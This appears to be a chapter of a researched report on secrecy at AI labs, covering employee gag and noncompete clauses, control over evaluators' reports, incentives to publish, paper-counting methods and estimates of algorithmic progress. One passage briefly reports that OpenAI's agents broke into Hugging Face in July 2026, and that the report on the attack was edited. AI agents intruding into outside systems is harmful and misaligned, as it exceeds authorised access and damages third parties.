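Such a clause caused a dispute at Google DeepMind in October and November 2026. On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's increasing work with the American and Israeli militaries. She said that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also quit over military work, posted the clause the same day. It came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024, and he complained that it had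 no exemption for protected disclosures, meaning whistleblowing that British law protects.

Current staff then checked their own contracts. Some found the same clause, and dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform. The Washington Post reviewed a contract and interviewed two unnamed current employees. One argued that the public has a right to know about AI's harms and that "often this is the only way that people find out" (quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*).

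On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Four days later a spokesperson said the clause in new hires' contracts no longer applied after they left. Google did not say whether it would amend existing contracts, which is what the protesting staff want. British law already voids any contract term that would stop a protected disclosure, but this covers only information about certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, such as crimes or risks to health and safety. A former employee who thought Gemini was falling behind its rivals would probably get no protection for saying so. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause and suspected its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

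OpenAI had dropped similar terms in 2024, after press reports about its exit agreements. The DeepMind dispute concerned military work and AI risks, and Google's concession does not let anyone describe unpublished methods. It still affects how to interpret the silence of former staff, because people who are allowed to praise an employer but not criticise it will give outsiders a flattering picture of how the work is going.

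DeepMind also uses noncompete clauses, which in some cases keep a departing AI developer from joining a rival for up to a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing*. Google said its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used noncompetes "selectively to protect our legitimate interests", according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce noncompetes.

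Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models publish because they worried about trade secrets, according to an October 2026 Reuters report summarised by Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, a fuller account in Russian, gives the companies' positions. Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve the reports of new evaluators, but says that the evaluators choose their own methods and reach their own conclusions. OpenAI says that it usually removes confidential information.

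In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI removed non-public data from a report on the attack and changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis. The researchers said their main conclusions survived the changes. That is somewhat reassuring about safety findings, but evaluators' reports will probably reveal little about training methods, because those details are the most likely to count as trade secrets.

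### What a lab gains by publishing

Companies began publishing research partly to attract recruits, and recruitment is the benefit of publishing with the best evidence. In *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Nur Ahmed tested the connection using 200 million job advertisements and 1.1 million publications from the American AI industry. He found that companies published more when they were recruiting, mainly in the fields where they wanted to hire. A lab that publishes more papers on a topic may therefore need specialists in that area, whether or not it is making progress there.

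Publishing has a drawback for employers too, because it shows rivals whom to hire. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) studied 150,000 computer scientists and found that papers at AI conferences predicted moves to top technology firms more strongly than moves to universities.

Publishing may also help the most prominent labs less with hiring than it once did. The Information reported that young researchers with PhDs queued constantly at OpenAI's booth at a major machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, even though frontier labs had been publishing less research. High pay and access to abundant computing power can attract people who would once have insisted on publishing. However, a queue at one conference is only an anecdote, and OpenAI might attract even better candidates if it published more.

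Credit matters to the company as well as to its researchers, since a respected paper shows customers and investors that the lab is technically strong. A published method may also become a standard that others build on, which helps a company whose products already use it. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, found that research activity among language-model specialists increased after Meta released the parameters of its first LLaMA model, so a company that gives away its work can get useful outside work in return. Publishing safety research may also help regulators trust a lab's account of its own precautions.

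### Why patents don't solve the problem

A drug company can publish the chemistry of a new medicine because a patent stops competitors from selling it, but a paper alone gives an AI company no such protection. *The Big Reveal*, a 2022 seminar abstract by Nur Ahmed (spelled "Ahmad" there), observes that publications, unlike patents, confer no property rights and make it more likely that others will appropriate the work.

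AI companies could patent more of their methods before publishing them, but enforcement would be hard. A competitor can use a copied training method inside its own data centre, and the model it sells may show no trace of the copying, whereas a copied drug has to be sold, so the patent holder can analyse it. Applying for a patent also makes the method public, in exchange for protection that may not work. Google obtained an American patent on the Transformer in 2019, and its rivals have continued to build Transformers.

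### The value of the lead

The main cost of publishing is the time during which a lab would otherwise have had the method to itself. Let v be the value of one month of exclusive use, and let m be the number of months before rivals would get the method anyway, perhaps by discovering it themselves or by hiring someone who knows it. If the lab waits d months before publishing, it gives up about v(m − d), or nothing if d is greater than m. Publication then makes sense when

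B(d) > v × max(m − d, 0)

where B(d) is the total benefit of publishing after a delay of d months. This benefit usually falls with time, because another group may publish first and take the credit.

As a made-up example, suppose a method is worth $5 million for each month of exclusive use and rivals are ten months behind. Publishing immediately would cost the lab $50 million, while publishing after six months would cost $20 million. If publishing brings $30 million in benefits either way, a sensible manager would refuse the paper now and approve it in six months. DeepMind's embargo fits this reasoning well, though a fixed embargo will be too short for some findings and too long for others.

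Nobody outside the lab can measure v or m, and the lab's managers are guessing too. Google published the Transformer in 2017 as an advance in machine translation and was slow to profit from it. Its managers would probably not have approved the paper so readily if they had foreseen how much it would help OpenAI.

Some people also worry that publishing research could feed an arms race. *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praises DeepMind for keeping research private, though it presents this only as a suspicion. A lab persuaded by the argument might withhold a method even when doing so brought no commercial advantage, which makes it harder to treat secrecy as a sign of a valuable lead.

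### What labs should be expected to publish

The comparison makes different predictions for different kinds of research.

| Finding | Benefit of publishing | Value of the lead lost | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method that makes a flagship model cheaper or better | Credit, hiring | High | Withhold, delay or remove details |
| Older method that the lab has replaced | Some credit | Low | Publish |
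| Idea that rivals already have | Some credit | Almost none | Publish, if anyone has time to write it up |
| Side project, such as a tool for scientists | Credit, hiring | Low, unless the lab plans to sell it | Publish |
| Safety research | Trust, hiring, adoption by other labs | Usually low | Publish |
| Result that makes the lab's own model look bad | Small or negative | Usually low | Withhold |

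The most direct support comes from Ahmed, who used machine learning to estimate the commercial value of companies' papers. He concluded that firms publish the less valuable ones to attract researchers while limiting how much valuable knowledge leaks out. He presented an early version of this work in July 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so companies probably selected papers this way even when they published freely.

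Habibi found a similar pattern in releases of trained models. When a model scored 10 points higher on a 100-point benchmark than the best existing open model, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open-source it. Google, for instance, kept its larger flagship models closed while releasing smaller ones. Habibi studied the release of model parameters, not papers, but a lab that is further ahead gives up more by releasing either.

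On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight model called gpt-oss and described its architecture, including the number of layers and the number of specialised subnetworks in each layer. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, without disclosing either number. Other developers had already published designs similar to that of gpt-oss, so OpenAI gave away little by describing it.

Side projects fit the prediction less neatly. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that under DeepMind's new restrictions it was hard to imagine the lab so readily releasing projects as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting the structure of proteins. She may be too pessimistic, since a protein model doesn't help OpenAI build chatbots. But DeepMind had already become more guarded about AlphaFold itself. It published a paper on the third version in May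 2024 without the code, which it released for academic use six months later. By then its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the system to design drugs. DeepMind's openness apparently depends on whether the work is a side project for its parent company's business, not just on whether it relates to language models.

The architecture papers that Google still publishes are the hardest case. Around the start of 2025, Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research posted *Titans*, which combines attention with a memory module whose parameters keep changing while the model reads. Later that year, Behrouz and others at Google posted *Nested Learning*, which develops the idea further. The comparison implies that Google would have kept either design private if it made Gemini much better.

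One possible explanation is that Google's managers saw little immediate value in these designs. The largest model in *Titans* had 760 million parameters, less than 0.5% of GPT-3's, and the largest in *Nested Learning* had 1.3 billion. Results at that size don't show whether a design would still help in a flagship model. Google may have tested the designs at a larger scale and rejected them, or it may not have tried. It may also have kept a better version private and let the researchers publish the general idea, which would earn them credit without giving rivals the settings that make it work. The papers are consistent with all of these possibilities, so neither is good evidence of what Gemini contains.

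## Counting lab papers, preprints and conference appearances

A single paper such as *Titans* is weak evidence of what a lab is doing. A fall in the lab's total number of papers would be more informative, because it would mean the lab had become more secretive or its researchers were busy with other work. Several research groups have tried to count papers, and there is reasonable evidence that Google published fewer on language models in 2024 than in 2023. There is much less evidence of a fall at OpenAI or Anthropic, which publish far fewer than Google.

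### Crediting a paper to a lab

Many AI papers have authors at several institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI and the other two at Stanford, someone counting OpenAI's papers could reasonably credit the company with a whole paper, half a paper or nothing.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, would credit OpenAI with half. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They then used fractional authorship, which gives each institution a share of a paper equal to its share of the authors:

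credit = authors at the institution / all authors

Two authors of four earn OpenAI 0.5, and two of ten would earn it 0.2. OpenAI gets the same fraction of the paper's citations.

Fractional authorship stops a lab from getting full credit for a large outside project that one of its employees joined. It cuts the companies' total by about two-fifths. But the method gives every author equal weight, whether they had the main idea or ran one experiment. A lab's total can also fall when its researchers write as many papers as before. If two OpenAI researchers used to write with two outsiders and now write with six, OpenAI's credit for each paper drops from 0.5 to 0.25.

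Companies usually prefer to count whole papers. Google Research's *Google at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) announces over 175 accepted papers at that year's conference and prints the Google authors' names in bold. A paper apparently counts in full even if only one of its authors is from Google.

A team led by John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of research, used a stricter rule in a July 2026 preprint. According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, the team credited a company with a paper only if the company had led the research. The table applies the three rules to the invented four-author paper, assuming the Stanford researchers led the work.

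| Who uses the rule | What counts | OpenAI's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Google Research | Any paper with an author at the company | 1 |
| Strauss and colleagues | The company's share of the authors | 0.5 |
| Ioannidis's team | Papers that the company led | 0 |

Researchers with two jobs complicate these counts. Of the 1,988 company authors that Ioannidis's team identified, 38% also had a post at a university or research institute. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, counted each distinct affiliation on a NeurIPS paper, so a professor who also works at Google can earn credit for both employers. Strauss and colleagues assigned each author to only one institution, choosing one of their eleven where they could, so they would credit someone who works at both Google and the University of Toronto entirely to Google.

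### What the databases miss

Strauss and colleagues arrived at these totals for the companies after adjusting for authorship:

| Company | Papers, January 2020 to March 2025 | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |

The label "Google DeepMind" is misleading because it combines DeepMind with the rest of Google. The total includes work from Google Research, the division behind *Titans*, so it can't isolate the effect of DeepMind's own publication rules. Carnegie Mellon had the most papers of any university, with 878, more than any company except Google.

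Most of the data came from OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work. OpenAlex includes most arXiv preprints but leaves out papers that companies post only on their own websites, and it had no papers from Anthropic. Strauss and colleagues added papers from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites, but not from Meta's. Meta's total of 64 is almost certainly much too low for a company that then had one of the most open research labs in the industry.

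The researchers also applied different inclusion rules to different companies. A paper from Google, Microsoft, Meta or a university had to have a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in its title or abstract. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the researchers counted all the research on their websites, including research blog posts, and excluded only system cards, product promotions and posts that duplicated a paper. An Anthropic blog post could therefore count while a DeepMind paper on robotics did not. If anything, this makes OpenAI and Anthropic look more productive relative to Google than they are.

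Searching by keyword is also unreliable, because authors use different terms for the same subject. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, which tallies the keywords on that year's papers, lists "Large Language Models" (201 appearances) and "LLM" (137) separately. The filter for OpenAlex covered both terms, but it would miss a paper that referred only to "reasoning models". If authors change their vocabulary, a fixed list of keywords finds fewer papers each year even when researchers write just as many.

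Citation totals are even more sensitive to missing data than paper counts. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to lack OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which described how to train a language model to follow instructions using human feedback. It had about 13,000 citations, and all its authors worked at OpenAI. Adding those citations would raise OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters, from 17,709 to about 30,700. The paper count would not change, because the data already contained an earlier version of the paper with no citations.

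Duplicates, by contrast, inflate the count. The researchers merged entries with the same title, keeping the peer-reviewed version where they could. This works for most papers but misses duplicates whose titles changed between versions, as the Chinchilla paper's did.

The published totals don't quite agree either. One table lists 1,527 company papers after adjustment for authorship, and another lists 1,272. The unadjusted figures for companies and universities add up to 8,261, which is below the overall total of 9,439, even though papers written jointly by the two groups would push the sum above it. It would be unwise to rely on any single figure to within 10 or 20%.

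Two correct counts of a lab's papers can differ widely. Fox Business counted 161 papers in OpenAI's archive in 2023, two and a half times the 64 credited to OpenAI here for a period ending in 2025. The Fox Business count included papers from before 2020 and didn't divide credit for papers among co-authors.

### The fall between 2023 and 2024

Strauss and colleagues also plotted each institution's output by year and found some evidence of a broad decline between 2023 and 2024. Excluding Meta, Google's output fell the most, in both number of papers and percentage terms. Microsoft's output also fell notably, but so did that of Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington.

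The universities' decline is suspicious because they had no chatbot to protect from competitors, and language models were attracting more researchers. A more likely explanation is that OpenAlex was incomplete when the researchers collected their data, soon after the end of 2024. It may not yet have included all of that year's papers or linked them to the authors' employers. Those gaps would have lowered Google's count too.

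A comparison with the universities can correct for such a gap. Suppose the database captures a proportion c of all papers, and that c changes from year to year but is the same for everyone. If G is Google's true output and U is the universities', then

(c₂G₂ / c₁G₁) ÷ (c₂U₂ / c₁U₁) = (G₂ / G₁) ÷ (U₂ / U₁)

and c drops out. To take invented numbers, suppose that Google's count falls from 300 to 180, which is 60% of the earlier figure, while the universities' count falls from 200 to 160, which is 80%. Dividing 0.6 by 0.8 gives 0.75. Google's output has then fallen by a quarter relative to the universities, not by the 40% that the raw count suggests.

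Some decline would remain after this correction because Google had the steepest percentage fall. The correction is inexact, since coverage probably varied between institutions. MIT, Stanford and New York University had no notable declines. Neither did OpenAI and Anthropic, but many of their papers came directly from their websites, so a delay at OpenAlex would not affect those papers.

Chance also makes yearly counts less reliable for the smaller labs. OpenAI's 64 papers over five and a quarter years come to about 12 a year. If papers appeared at random times at that average rate, the yearly count would have a standard deviation of about √12, or 3.5, so a drop from 12 papers to 8 would not be unusual. Google averaged about 185 papers a year, for which the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 14, or 7% of the average, so chance is unlikely to explain a steep fall in its output.

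Strauss and colleagues suggest that DeepMind may have deliberately published less for competitive reasons, or that it may have had less to publish as it changed from a pure research lab into the developer of the Gemini product.

The six-month embargo on DeepMind's strategic papers might also have produced a temporary fall. If a lab that writes ten such papers a month has to start holding each one for six months, it releases none for half a year and then goes back to releasing ten a month. Its yearly total drops by 60 in the year the rule begins and recovers in the next, although every paper eventually appears. If DeepMind's embargo took effect during 2024, part of Google's decline was only a delay. Data ending in March 2025 stop too early to show a recovery.

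### Number, share and output per researcher

A lab's output can rise while its share of the field falls, because AI research has grown so quickly. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, examined 56,800 papers from five leading conferences: AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS. The conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. (IJCAI was not held in 2014, so a little of the growth comes from having an extra conference.)

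Suppose a lab had 60 papers at these conferences in 2014 and 300 in 2024. Both numbers are invented. Its share was

60 / 1,206 = 5.0% in 2014

300 / 12,026 = 2.5% in 2024

The lab's output rose fivefold while its share halved from 5%, so a journalist could truthfully report either growth or decline. The lab would have needed almost 600 papers to keep its 5% share.

The number of papers a lab publishes is usually more useful than its share of the field's papers for judging whether it has become secretive. OpenAI's share falls when universities in Beijing write more papers, even if OpenAI publishes as much as before. The share is better for judging how much a lab influences the field, or how much of the public literature an outsider would miss by ignoring that lab.

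The number of papers is easy to confuse with the share of papers. MIT Sloan, summarising Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson's 2023 study of industry's dominance, says the number of papers with industry co-authors has nearly doubled since 2000. The figure is probably a share. The field grew so much over that period that if companies had only doubled their number of papers, their share would have collapsed, and the researchers could hardly have described them as dominant.

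Submissions have grown almost as fast as published papers. According to *Self-rankings as a predictor of scientific impact beyond peer review*, researchers submitted 1,676 papers to ICML in 2017 and 12,107 in 2025, while submissions to NeurIPS rose from 3,240 to 21,575. A lab that submitted the same number of papers to either conference in both years would have seen its share of submissions fall by about 85%.

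Output per researcher, the third measure, is in principle the best of the three for detecting secrecy because it accounts for how much work a lab had available to publish. Suppose a lab with 200 researchers publishes 100 papers a year, or 0.5 per researcher. It then grows to 1,000 researchers and publishes 200 papers a year, or 0.2 per researcher. The number of papers has doubled, but output per researcher has fallen by 60%.

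It is hard to find out how many researchers a lab employs. Ioannidis's team found only eight people at OpenAI who had written five or more papers, and Herald Business compares them with a workforce of about 4,500, which makes them less than 0.2% of employees. But the 4,500 include sales, legal and customer support staff, and presumably many recent recruits who haven't had time to write five papers. The comparison therefore doesn't show what proportion of OpenAI's scientists publish, or whether that proportion has changed.

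### NeurIPS 2025

The December 2025 NeurIPS conference shows how these choices affect a count. The organisers accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, according to NeurIPS (2025). Google's roughly 175 papers therefore made up about 3.3% of the programme, counting each one in full. Fractional authorship would give a lower figure, so comparing the 175 with Google's average of 185 a year in the earlier study would not show that almost all of its papers now go to NeurIPS.

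The source of the denominator matters too. Paper Copilot lists 5,526 NeurIPS submissions, of which 5,275 were accepted. That implies an acceptance rate of 95%, but the true rate was about 25%, so the list evidently leaves out most of the rejected papers. It would be fine for calculating a lab's share of accepted papers but useless for calculating its success rate.

Acceptance also depends partly on luck. *Self-rankings as a predictor of scientific impact beyond peer review* describes a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second, independent review. If a lab submits 100 papers, each with a one-in-four chance of acceptance, it can expect 25 acceptances, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. The same lab could easily have 21 papers at one conference and 29 at the next with equally good work.

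Comparisons between years also need care. Praas and colleagues analysed every paper accepted in 2025, whereas the 2024 assessment they built on looked mainly at the few papers that the organisers had selected for talks or special attention. A lab could rise or fall between the two analyses just because its papers were more or less likely to be selected.

Praas and colleagues report that researchers from Qwen, Princeton and the University of Washington led the three best papers. Qwen is Alibaba's AI model team, and Alibaba scored only 26 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index that month. A company can evidently publish prize-winning research while revealing little about its flagship model.

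### Talks, workshops and sponsorship

Google did much more at NeurIPS 2025 than present papers. Google Research reports that the company was a Diamond sponsor, had a booth, sponsored workshops for women and Latin American researchers, and took part in over 70 competitions, workshops and tutorials. The official programme listed 102 such events (63 workshops, 20 tutorials and 19 competitions). If Google's figure refers to these events, the company took part in about two-thirds of them but contributed to only 3% of the papers.

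The difference arises because a company counts as "involved" in an event if just one of its people takes part. People affiliated with Google spoke at or helped organise workshops on mathematical reasoning, music, smart cities and animal communication, among many others. An outsider in the audience might learn something from an unguarded answer, but the number of appearances mostly reflects how many well-known researchers a company employs.

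NeurIPS also has an expo, a programme of industry sessions separate from the papers. Google used it to demonstrate a safety system for generative AI, give a talk on AI agents for professional work and run a workshop on using several agents together in industry. Sessions like these show what a company wants to sell or recruit for.

Sponsorship is even weaker evidence of openness, because a company can pay for a booth without presenting any research. OpenAI's booth in Seoul, for example, drew queues that showed its appeal to recruits but not how much it published.

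### Startups and citations

Ioannidis's team covered the most companies, 317 AI firms valued at more than $1 billion each. Herald Business reports that 166 of them, or 52.4%, had not led a published paper between 1998 and 2025. The newspaper's headline makes the stronger claim that they had published no papers at all, but the 166 would include any company whose staff had only contributed to papers led by others.

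The team also found that these companies led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide in 2025, about 0.1%. Industry's total share is higher, because the preprint covers only startups, leaving out Google, Microsoft and Meta, which together wrote over 90% of the company papers in Strauss and colleagues' data. Many of the 317 build products on other companies' models and may have no new training methods to describe.

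Sixteen companies produced 59.9% of the startups' papers and received 92% of the citations. OpenAI received 39.4% of the citations, followed by Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition company that is not a frontier lab, with 26.6%. Megvii had 53 papers with more than 200 citations, and OpenAI had 30.

OpenAI's large share of citations doesn't show that it still publishes important work. Old papers collect citations for years, so a lab that stopped publishing in 2023 could have a higher total in 2026 than in 2023. Strauss and colleagues found that company papers were much more likely than university papers to be among the most-cited 1%, even after allowing for the topic. This may be partly because researchers cite the papers behind products they use.

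Ioannidis's team found a correlation of only 0.017 between a company's valuation and its number of papers. With 317 companies, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 1/√317, or 0.06, positive or negative, so the result is indistinguishable from zero. The team concluded that investors pay almost no attention to a company's academic record and rely on private information or other criteria. Valuations depend on sales and market conditions as well as technology, so this is only modest evidence that paper counts are a poor guide to a company's strength.

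Ioannidis had worried about this kind of secrecy before, when he used the term "stealth research" for the unpublished claims of Theranos, a blood-testing company once valued at $9 billion, whose technology turned out to be fraudulent. The comparison fits an AI company that sells an untested medical tool. It fits a frontier lab less well, because outsiders can test a chatbot once it is on sale, even if they don't know how the lab built it.

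The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the team acknowledged that it would miss research that circulated only inside a company or whose authors did not disclose their affiliation. The results, as summarised by Herald Business, are mostly totals over many years, so they show that startups publish little but not that startups publish less than they used to.

### What the papers contain

While labs stopped describing their flagship models, AI papers in general became more open. Coakley and colleagues used a language model to check each experimental paper for seven items that help others repeat the work, including code, data and hardware. They compared its answers with human judgements, including a manual check of 160 randomly chosen papers. The share of papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, and the share with both open code and data rose from 11% to 64%.

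From these figures they estimated how many of the papers other researchers could reproduce. An earlier study had reproduced 86% of the papers that shared code and data, and 33% of those that shared only data. In 2024, 64% of papers shared both and another 27% used open data without sharing code, so the estimate is

0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

compared with 28% in 2014. The increase in sharing is well documented, but the estimate is much shakier than it looks. The 86% comes from seven papers and the 33% from fifteen.

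This trend toward more open papers is compatible with growing secrecy at the frontier labs. The 12,026 conference papers of 2024 came from researchers worldwide, most of whom have no commercial model to protect. A lab can also share all the code for a small experiment while disclosing nothing about the model it sells. Judging the labs by the average openness of AI papers would therefore get the direction of change wrong.

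A count also gives every paper the same weight, whatever its subject. Google Research's list of accepted papers for NeurIPS 2025 includes one on generating creative chess puzzles and several on bandits, which are mathematical problems about making choices with limited information. It also includes *DataRater*, on choosing training data automatically, and *PiKE*, on adjusting the mixture of data during training. Google doesn't disclose Gemini's data mixture, so these two papers would interest a competitor far more than the one on chess puzzles. Jeff Dean, who told his staff in 2023 to hold off on sharing their work, is a co-author of *DataRater*.

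A lab could therefore keep its total steady while disclosing much less about its methods. Suppose it publishes 50 papers on training methods and 10 on safety in one year, then 20 on methods and 40 on safety in another. The total is 60 both times, but in the second year outsiders get less than half as many papers that would help them estimate algorithmic progress. Strauss and colleagues found that safety and reliability papers made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. They sorted those papers into eight categories but did not divide the rest into papers that explain a training method and papers that only report results.

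## Estimating algorithmic progress from published results

Outsiders can measure how efficient a developer's methods are when its papers report how well a model performs and how much compute went into training it. By comparing models of different ages, researchers have estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls severalfold each year. These estimates vary widely and are least reliable for the frontier labs, which no longer publish the necessary figures.

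### Effective compute

Most of these researchers use effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the quality of the methods:

E = C × A

C is training compute, and A is the efficiency of training methods relative to those of a reference date, when A equals 1. If A has since risen to 4, one operation now improves the model as much as four did then. Effective compute, A × C, is the compute a developer would have needed to train an equally good model with the reference date's methods.

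Suppose a lab's effective compute grows 12-fold from one model to the next. If the lab tripled its training compute, its methods became 12 / 3 = 4 times as efficient. If it used six times as much training compute, they became only 12 / 6 = 2 times as efficient. The new model would score the same either way, so an outsider who doesn't know the training compute can't tell a fourfold efficiency gain from a twofold one.

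A includes everything other than compute that improves the model, such as better training data. This is why Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

### Fitting a scaling law to published models

The simplest way to estimate A is to choose a level of performance and track the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020 and found that the compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. The answer depends heavily on the level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88%. The second figure implies about a 250,000-fold gain per year, which is not believable as a trend.

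Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted one equation to many models so that they didn't have to choose a level. They collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text, drawing on around 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own. They needed each model's loss, publication date, parameter count and amount of training data, but all four were available for only about 231 models.

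They started from the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted for Chinchilla. With the constants renamed, so that E can stand for effective compute, it is

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

As before, L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and L₀ the unavoidable error. The constants a, b, α and β set the penalties for a limited model and limited data. To allow for better methods, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow over time:

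N_eff = N × e^(gt) and D_eff = D × e^(ht)

Here t is the number of years since the reference date, and g and h are the rates at which better methods increase effective parameters and effective data. Compute is roughly 6ND, so the rates add, and A = e^((g + h)t). For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

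The team tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. The preferred version omits L₀, which the data were too noisy to estimate precisely. It gives a doubling time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), equivalent to a 2.7-fold gain per year (1.8 to 6.4).

If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, methods became about 22,000 times as efficient over that period, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. But Ho and colleagues did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain between any two models in their data, because nobody in 2014 had trained a language model large enough for the comparison.

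The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that this is false and could distort the result, because labs decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. A lab with poor methods may use more data to compensate. If its model then does no better than its rivals' models, the fit underestimates how useful data are and overestimates how much of the improvement over the years came from better methods. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University described xAI's Grok 4 as such a case, saying that the company tried to "brute force their way to a result" (quoted in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* on the AI news site Transformer). If the labs with the best methods also have the most data, the bias runs the other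 way.

Whitfill has some evidence that the estimate is too high. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit put it at about 0.04. Taken at face value, the difference means the fit overstates the growth rate ninefold, so the doubling time would be about six years rather than eight months. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two values could differ for many other reasons. Anson Ho, the criticised paper's first author, later called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

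### Gains that grow with scale

It is also hard to identify the inventions that would account for a 22,000-fold gain. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, changing one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the model encodes word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, the changes, including the switch from the LSTM (a recurrent network) to the Transformer, improved efficiency 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate effects. Including published estimates for changes they did not test, such as better data, raised the total to about 76-fold.

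They found most of the missing gain when they trained models of several sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from 7.9 times at an easy loss target to 29 times at a harder one. They then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and estimated the total gain as roughly

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The first number is the gain from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer trained under Kaplan's scaling rule. The second is the gain from correcting that rule, as the Chinchilla paper did, and the third covers everything else. The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The result is within a factor of seven of 22,000 and corresponds to a gain of about 2.1 times a year.

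If this is right, A depends on C as well as on researchers' discoveries, because an invention from 2017 saves more compute each time a lab trains a larger model. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A series of ever larger models of this type becomes 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but it shows no progress when compared with ordinary Transformers, because it is always twice as efficient as they are. An outsider could therefore measure rapid algorithmic progress at a lab that was training the same design on more chips each year.

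The experiments were small relative to the size of the claim. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the team had to extrapolate over about five orders of magnitude of compute. When the team varied the measured difference in scaling by 25%, the two large gains still made up most of the total. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the product C × A is wrong but suggests another reason for the pattern. Researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have found more methods that help small models.

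### How much of the gain comes from data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han ran experiments on training data, which Gundlach and colleagues had not done. Patel and Han took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of recipe and collection, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different text collections are not comparable.

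Better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12 over the period, and better recipes improved it by a factor of 3.7. Combining the newest data with the newest recipe improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, much less than the 44 expected from multiplying the separate gains. Millidge had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data mattered most, though he also saw signs that labs such as DeepSeek were starting to make larger architectural changes.

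Patel and Han give reasons not to apply their ratio to frontier models. Small models benefit more from carefully filtered text, and much of the research on recipes aims to keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that small experiments can't measure. They also used only public recipes and text, so their 1.57 excludes any gains from secret methods or datasets at frontier labs.

### When labs withhold the numbers

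The method Ho and colleagues used in 2024 requires a loss, a parameter count and a token count for every model. The GPT-3 paper reports all three, but outsiders usually have none of them for current frontier models.

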